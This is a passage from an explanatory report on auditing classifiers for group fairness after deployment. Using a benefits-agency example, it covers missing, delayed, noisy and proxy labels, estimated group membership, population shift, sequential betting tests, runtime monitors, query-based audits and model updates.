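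At the thresholds fixed before the test, pass-or-fail verdicts changed only when their sampling interval contained the tolerance. Across all the models for which these verdicts were counted, 8 of the 22 verdicts with such an interval changed, and none of the other 58 did. A suite with a third verdict, "not enough data", would have reported it for all 22.

This pattern is not guaranteed to hold. Zhang and Chu looked for it only after seeing most of the results, although they fixed the rule in advance for the larger language model. At another threshold they explored, FP8 changed a verdict whose interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points, well above the tolerance.

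They propose a protocol with six steps:

1. **Declare.** Before scoring anything, the auditor lists the acceptable configurations, including the one in use and a high-precision reference, and specifies the groups, weights and tests.
2. **Check.** The auditor confirms that the computer is really using the declared settings.
3. **Score.** The auditor runs the same model at least twice under each configuration.
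4. **Measure.** The auditor counts the changed decisions and reports the lowest and highest value of each statistic across all runs, which Zhang and Chu call the stability interval.
5. **Classify.** The auditor states whether each verdict is the same in every run and, separately, whether its sampling interval contains the tolerance.
6. **Resolve.** If a verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor either audits the one in use or narrows the list, and says which.

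The auditor makes the list because a company could otherwise choose the configuration under which its model passes. The extra runs cost little in a small audit. Zhang and Chu's 32-bit runs of the smaller language model cost about $42 per million decisions on a rented processor, so scoring 2,000 claims would cost less than ten cents.

The protocol reopens the audit whenever the processor, driver or number format changes. The old result stands only if rerunning the audit records gives the same decisions and verdicts. The benefits agency could treat such a change as a new version of its software and run check 4 on it. The software's current scores of 0.2 and 0.6 are too far from the threshold of 0.5 for rounding errors to matter, but a version with finer scores would have some claims close enough to the threshold for rounding to change their decisions.

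## What changes when the classifier is in use?

Before release, the benefits agency could check every claim in its audit set, but afterwards it normally checks only the claims that its software selects. The investigators' results contain some mistakes and arrive weeks or months later, when the population of claimants may have changed.

### Labels for only one decision

Suppose the 2,000 claims in the benefits example arrive after release, and the agency investigates the 1,000 that score 0.6. It finds errors in 150 of group A's 250 investigated claims and 450 of group B's 750, so it can still calculate the PPV, which is 60% in both groups. It can also check calibration at a score of 0.6, but not at 0.2.

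The agency cannot calculate the FPR or FNR. Using only the labelled claims would give an FPR of 100% and an FNR of zero in both groups, because the agency investigated every claim that has a label. The true values depend on how many of the 1,000 uninvestigated claims contain errors, which could be anywhere from none to all. The agency can narrow this range by also checking a random 100 of the uninvestigated claims in each group. The table assumes that 20 of each 100 contain errors.

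| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, from investigations alone | 12% to 100% | 55% to 100% |
| FNR, from investigations alone | 0% to 83% | 0% to 36% |
| FPR, with 100 extra checks (95% interval) | 13% to 16% | 58% to 62% |
| FNR, with 100 extra checks (95% interval) | 39% to 58% | 7% to 13% |

Without the extra checks, the FPR could be up to 88 points higher in group B or up to 45 points higher in group A. With them, the agency can be confident that the gap is close to 46 points. In group A, the sample implies that about 600 of the 750 uninvestigated claims are correct, give or take 55. Adding the 100 correct claims that the agency investigated gives 645 to 755 correct claims, so the FPR is between 100/755 and 100/645. The FNR is less certain because it depends on the number of missed errors, estimated at 150, give or take the same 55.

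The agency could avoid the extra checks by using the scores in place of labels, but then it would assume the calibration it wants to test.

The agency can also run random checks continuously. If it checks each low-scoring claim with a probability of 10%, it can count each checked claim as ten. In group A it would check about 75 such claims and find about 60 correct, which represent about 600 correct low-scoring claims. This works only if every claim has some chance of being checked. About 80% of the extra checks would burden people who made no mistake, so the agency should avoid delaying their payments.

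Similarly, lenders learn whether an applicant repays only for those they accept. To learn this for a random sample of the others, they would have to lend to people they expect to default.

### Labels that arrive late

Some labels by definition take a long time to arrive. COMPAS was tested on how well it predicted a new arrest within two years, and the labels for such a score are not complete until two years after the prediction.

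Using only the labels that have arrived can be misleading, because some outcomes take longer to confirm than others. Suppose investigators close every correct claim within a month but take longer to prove half of the errors. After a month, group A's closed cases would be 100 correct claims and 75 with errors, so the PPV would appear to be 43% instead of 60%.

The agency can avoid this by waiting until nearly every case from a given month has closed before it evaluates the classifier on that month's cases. In the meantime, it can track quantities that need no labels, such as the selection rate and the distribution of scores.

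### Unreliable labels

Investigators' records are sometimes wrong. Suppose investigators record an error in 10% of correct claims and miss the error in 20% of claims that contain one. Among claims that score 0.6, of which 60% really contain errors, they will record errors in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%. Among claims that score 0.2, they will record errors in 24%. A perfectly calibrated score will therefore appear to have an ECE of 0.05 in group A and 0.07 in group B.

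A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. Taking a majority vote among investigators does not generally remove the bias either. With three independent investigators of this quality, the majority would record errors in 55% of the claims that score 0.6.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the labels instead. If an investigator records an error with probability a when the claim is correct and b when it is not, the corrected label is

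(recorded label − a)/(b − a).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a recorded error counts as 1.29 and a recorded correct claim as −0.14. At a score of 0.6, the corrected labels average 0.52 × 1.29 − 0.48 × 0.14, or about 0.60, the true share of errors. The tester then computes the binned ECE from the corrected labels. The correction magnifies sampling noise, so in this example the tester needs about twice as many records for the same precision.

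The tester usually doesn't know a and b, but can estimate them if several investigators label the same cases. Three investigators can give eight combinations of answers, and the shares of cases with each combination provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each investigator. Two investigators provide too few numbers, unless the tester splits the cases into high and low scores and the two parts have different base rates.

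In one experiment, Hanada and Futami gave noisy labels from simulated annotators to methods that adjust a classifier's scores. On US income data, the ECE averaged 0.066 before adjustment. Adjusting the scores to match the noisy labels raised it to 0.092, while adjusting them to corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. On a medical survey dataset, however, one adjustment method increased the ECE even with corrected labels.

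The method assumes that annotators make independent mistakes and that their error rates do not depend on the score among cases with the same true label. An investigator who sees a high score may search harder for an error, which would violate the second assumption. The agency should therefore hide the scores from the people who label its audit set. If investigators are stricter with one group, the agency also needs separate error rates for each group.

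### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm widely used in US health care to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

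Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

An ordinary test could have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The score could pass a check of calibration within groups if the label is cost, but it fails if the label is illness, because patients with equal scores have different levels of need in the two groups.

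The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose most of the errors in group B's claims are misspelt addresses, and most of those in group A's claims lead to overpayments. A score of 0.6 would mean a 60% chance of an error in both groups, but a much higher chance of lost money in group A. If the agency wants to recover money, "contains an error" is the wrong label for it to predict.

More data with the same label cannot reveal this, so the tester needs a second measure that is closer to the classifier's purpose, at least for a sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three candidate labels for the health-care case (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name the proxies that a system uses and explain why they represent its social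 goal.

### Unrecorded group membership

Many organisations do not record the attributes that define the groups a tester wants to compare. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race. Regulators and researchers have therefore estimated race from names and addresses.

A common method for estimating a person's group, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the proportion of people with that surname who belong to each group and updates it using the group make-up of the person's neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a claimant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in the claimant's area. The odds that the claimant belongs to group B are then 0.6/0.4 × 3 = 4.5, or a probability of about 82%. The method assumes that surname and area are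 unrelated within each group.

Testers often assign each person to the most probable group, and some of these assignments are wrong. Suppose the method assigns 80% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agency's decisions. Among people with correct claims, those assigned to group A would be 560 actual members and 100 members of group B. Their FPR would be 21%, compared with 48% for those assigned to group B. The estimated gap would be 27 points, although the true gap is 46.

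The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the estimate relies on addresses, and the agency's software also gives higher scores to claims from areas where most people belong to group B. The table shows correct claims only.

| | Number | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, in mostly group A areas | 560 | 30 |
| Group A, in mostly group B areas | 140 | 70 |
| Group B, in mostly group A areas | 100 | 20 |
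| Group B, in mostly group B areas | 400 | 280 |

The true FPRs are still 14.3% and 60%. But a tester who assigns each person to the main group in that person's area finds that 50 of 660 people in one group were investigated (8%) and 350 of 540 in the other (65%), a gap of 57 points. The proxy is right 80% of the time in both examples, so the size and direction of the bias can't be determined from its accuracy alone.

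If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the tester can correct for them much as Hanada and Futami correct labels. Otherwise, the safest approach is to ask a random sample of people which group they belong to. The sample can still mislead if the people who respond differ from those who don't.

### When the population changes

A classifier's error rates can change even when its program does not. The first change in the table doubles the number of group A's claims that score 0.6, perhaps because more of the group's members now have several jobs. In the second, the agency gives group B a clearer form, and the share of that group's high-scoring claims that contain errors falls from 60% to 40%.

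| | Errors among claims scored 0.6 | FPR, A | FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 60% in both groups | 14% | 60% |
| More high scores in group A | 60% in both groups | 33% | 60% |
| Clearer form for group B | 60% in A, 40% in B | 14% | 69% |

After the first change, the score is still calibrated and the FPR gap has narrowed from 46 points to 27. A tester would notice this change without labels, because the distribution of scores has shifted.

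The clearer form doesn't change the distribution of scores, but it breaks calibration in group B, creates a PPV gap of 20 points and widens the FPR gap to 55 points. Group B's members make fewer mistakes, but those who make none are more likely to be investigated, because correct claims now make up a larger share of high-scoring claims. The agency can detect this change because the success rate of its investigations in group B falls. If the form had changed the error rate only among low-scoring claims, only random checks would reveal it.

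The classifier can also cause the change. If claimants learn what triggers an investigation, for example, they may fill in their forms differently.

### Why daily testing raises false alarms

An agency that expects such changes will want to test its software often. But an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the tester runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the agency tests daily on new, independent claims, false alarms accumulate as they do across a long list of checks, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%.

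Adding each day's claims to the earlier ones makes the results more similar from day to day, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 37% after 100 equally spaced tests. An agency that tested forever would eventually get a false alarm even if the true gap were always zero, because chance would push the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the times the tester might look at the results. If the limit is 5%, a classifier without a gap has at most a 5% chance of ever failing the test, so the tester can check after every claim and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

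### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test as a gambling game. An imaginary gambler suspects that the classifier treats two groups differently and starts with a wealth of 1. To compare FPRs, the tester takes one correct claim from each group at a time and updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (B's decision − A's decision)].

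A decision counts as 1 if the agency investigated the claim and 0 if it didn't. The bet λ lies between −1 and 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the pair. If λ is 0.5, the gambler's wealth grows by half when the agency investigated only the claim from group B, and halves when it investigated only the claim from group A. If the agency investigated both or neither, the wealth stays the same.

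When the FPRs are equal, the two decisions have the same average, so no choice of λ can make the expected wealth grow. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester reports a gap when the wealth reaches 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however often anyone checks.

When a gap exists, the wealth of a gambler who bets in the right direction tends to grow. With the benefits example's FPRs of 14.3% and 60% and a constant λ of 0.5, the wealth reaches 20 after about 18 pairs on average. With FPRs of 10% and 15%, the best constant λ is 0.23, and reaching 20 takes about 520 pairs. An ordinary test needs 683 people per group to detect that gap 80% of the time.

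The comparison flatters the betting test, because a real tester does not know the best bet. Chugg and colleagues start with λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, using a standard learning rule that bets more on whichever group has had more positive decisions so far. They proved that this test will eventually detect any gap, however small. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) gives the order of the expected waiting time as

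(1/gap²) × ln(1/(false-alarm rate × gap²)),

so detecting half the gap takes slightly more than four times as many pairs.

If the budget runs out first, the tester may decide the result with one random draw. With a wealth of 8, for example, the tester rejects with probability 8/20, or 40%. This increases power without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%, but an agency might find it hard to defend a verdict that depended on a random number.

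Chugg and colleagues extend the method to tolerances above zero, to data collected by known random rules, such as the agency's 10% checks, and to models or populations that change during the test. Their experiments used credit, census and insurance data. The test can allow for change because the two rates can vary over time as long as they stay equal to each other. If both groups' FPRs rise by the same amount, the gambler's expected wealth still does not grow. However, the gambler may lose money on chance fluctuations during a long period without a gap, and must win it back before the test can detect a gap that opens later.

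### Monitors that report after every decision

A betting test reports when it has found a gap, but an agency may also want a continuously updated estimate of the gap's size. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built programs called runtime monitors that give an interval for a group measure after each new event.

At 95% confidence, a pointwise monitor has at most a 5% chance of giving a wrong interval at any given moment, while a uniform monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost certainly give a wrong interval at least once. An agency that will act on the first alarming interval therefore needs a uniform monitor.

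Uniform intervals are wider than pointwise ones. For a single rate, a standard pointwise bound gives a margin of 4.3 points after 1,000 decisions. A simple way to make the bound uniform is to divide the 5% risk among all future moments, which widens the margin to 9.5 points. Henzinger and colleagues use a sharper method based on the mathematics of betting.

The monitors were tested on two simulated systems. For a bank that lends to two groups, they estimated differences and ratios in acceptance rates. For a college that sets an entry mark, they estimated how much qualified students spend on average to reach it. Each update took less than a millisecond.

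These monitors rely on the assumption that events follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state. They also require those chances to stay fixed, so they do not cover the population changes described above. Cano and colleagues show that a monitor cannot support any conclusion about the long run without some assumption about how the process changes. For example, a coin could land tails for a million tosses and heads on every toss after that, and nothing in the first million tosses would reveal the coming switch.

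An outside monitor may see less than the bank does, for example each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. The visible events can then depend on each other in complicated ways. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, still obtain valid intervals if the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern and the tester knows an upper limit on how long the effects of its past take to fade. A lower limit gives narrower intervals. An outsider may find it hard to establish such a limit for a real bank.

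### Testing by queries alone

A regulator or researcher who cannot see an organisation's records may only be able to submit cases to its classifier and read the outputs. This requires a pool of realistic cases and, to compare error rates, the correct label for each case, because the classifier returns only its own output. The results apply to people like those in the pool, who may differ from the people the classifier is used on in practice.

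Each query can take time or money, so it helps to stop early. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the tester submits cases in random order and keeps comparing the best-fitting pair of group rates whose gap is within the tolerance with the best-fitting pair whose gap exceeds it. The classifier fails once the replies are about 16 times as probable under the second pair as under the first, and passes once they are about five times as probable under the first as under the second. The result is inconclusive if neither happens within 4,000 queries or before the pool runs out.

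The experiments compared income predictions for men and women, with a tolerance of 5 points. They measured how many queries the test took when the classifier returned decisions, scores or the log-odds of its scores. Here are the average query counts over 20 runs for one of the models.

| Data and rate compared | True gap (points) | Decisions | Scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
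| Older census data, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California survey, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | mostly inconclusive |
| Older census data, true positive rate | 7.5 | mostly inconclusive | mostly inconclusive | mostly inconclusive |

A tester who sees only decisions often needs more queries, because a decision does not show whether a case was close to the threshold. They also cannot check calibration or predict what would happen at another threshold. But scores do not always help, and tests based on them compare the groups' average scores rather than their selection rates. In the benefits example, the average scores differ by 20 points and the selection rates by 50. If the agency investigated everybody, the selection rates would be equal, but the average scores would still differ by 20 points.

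Early stopping can leave a test inconclusive. For the first row of the table, the test based on decisions reached the right verdict in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, while a test with a fixed sample of 4,000 was right in every run. The stopping limits also have no exact guarantee on the error rates, unlike those of the betting test.

### Choosing queries adaptively

A tester can save more queries by choosing each one based on earlier replies. Suppose an outsider knows that an agency investigates every claim above some amount, but not what the amount is. The outsider sorts 1,000 claims by amount and submits the middle one first. If the agency would investigate it, the cut-off is lower, and otherwise it is higher. Halving the remaining range each time locates the cut-off in about ten queries. The outsider can then work out the decision on all 1,000 claims, and both groups' selection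 rates, without further queries.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, apply this idea to more complicated classifiers and to several groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the reply gives only the differences between their decisions. For two groups, the reply is 1, 0 or −1. The tester works as follows:

1. List the candidate rules that could describe how the classifier's decisions differ between groups.
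2. Draw a random set of people, one from each group.
3. If all the remaining candidates predict the same reply, skip the query. Otherwise, submit it and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
4. After enough draws, pick any remaining candidate and use it to estimate the gaps in selection rates.

Estimating selection rates directly takes a number of queries proportional to the number of groups divided by the square of the permitted error. With the adaptive method, the number can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/error once the error is small, but only if the candidate rules have a finite "multi-star number". This number measures how many separate queries a tester might need to rule out candidates that each differ from a given rule in a single place.

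Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, German credit and student data. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than direct estimation. When the true classifier was on a finite list of candidates, reconstructing the whole classifier sometimes gave essentially no error, but reconstruction reveals far more about a company's model. The adaptive method can also show where disparities are concentrated. On COMPAS, for example, disparities varied with the number of earlier arrests.

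The saving depends on the list in step 1. If an agency's real rule is not on that list, the surviving candidate may be wrong about the cases the tester skipped. Random sampling doesn't need a list, so it is a sensible check on the adaptive result.

### After the model is updated

An audit can take months, and the company may replace its model before the audit ends. In principle, the result for the old model then provides no evidence about the new one, which can have a very different gap even if it is more accurate overall.

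One earlier approach treats a past audit as still valid only if the new model gives the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), Ajarra and Basu object that this set has to be so large that the model can hardly change. They propose that the company tell the auditor what type of model it may switch to. The auditor then uses the audit data to find models of that type whose gap in selection rates is about the same as the old model's. The auditor has to find one such model in the weaker version of the task and all of them in the stronger version.

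They proved that the number of labelled records needed for the weaker version is roughly proportional to the SP dimension of the new type of model, divided by the square of the permitted error. The SP dimension measures how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce. It is never larger than the models' VC dimension, which was used earlier to measure the richness of collections of groups. More flexible models generally take more data to audit, and no amount of data is enough for types with an infinite VC dimension.

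The experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, and used a finite sample of candidate models. With 1,000 records, the auditor's estimate of the share of candidates that kept the old gap was off by no more than half a percentage point. The estimate of the gap was off by 0.8 points on student data and 2.3 points on COMPAS. The larger error would matter to an auditor whose tolerance was only a few points.

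Replacing a model can leave one gap between groups unchanged while changing others. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its software with a lottery that investigates a random 25% of group A's claims and 75% of group B's. The selection rates stay the same, but the PPV falls from 60% in both groups to 30% in group A and 50% in group B, and group A's FPR rises from 14% to 25%. The selection rates from an earlier audit would still be accurate for the lottery, but the error rates would not.

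The old labels are often more useful than the verdict on the old version, because they describe the claims rather than the model. The agency can run the new version on last year's claims and compute its error rates immediately, as long as the population has not changed much. But if the agency investigated only the claims that the old version flagged, it has no labels for those that only the new version would flag. The random checks of low-scoring claims also supply such labels, which is a good reason to start the checks on the day of release.
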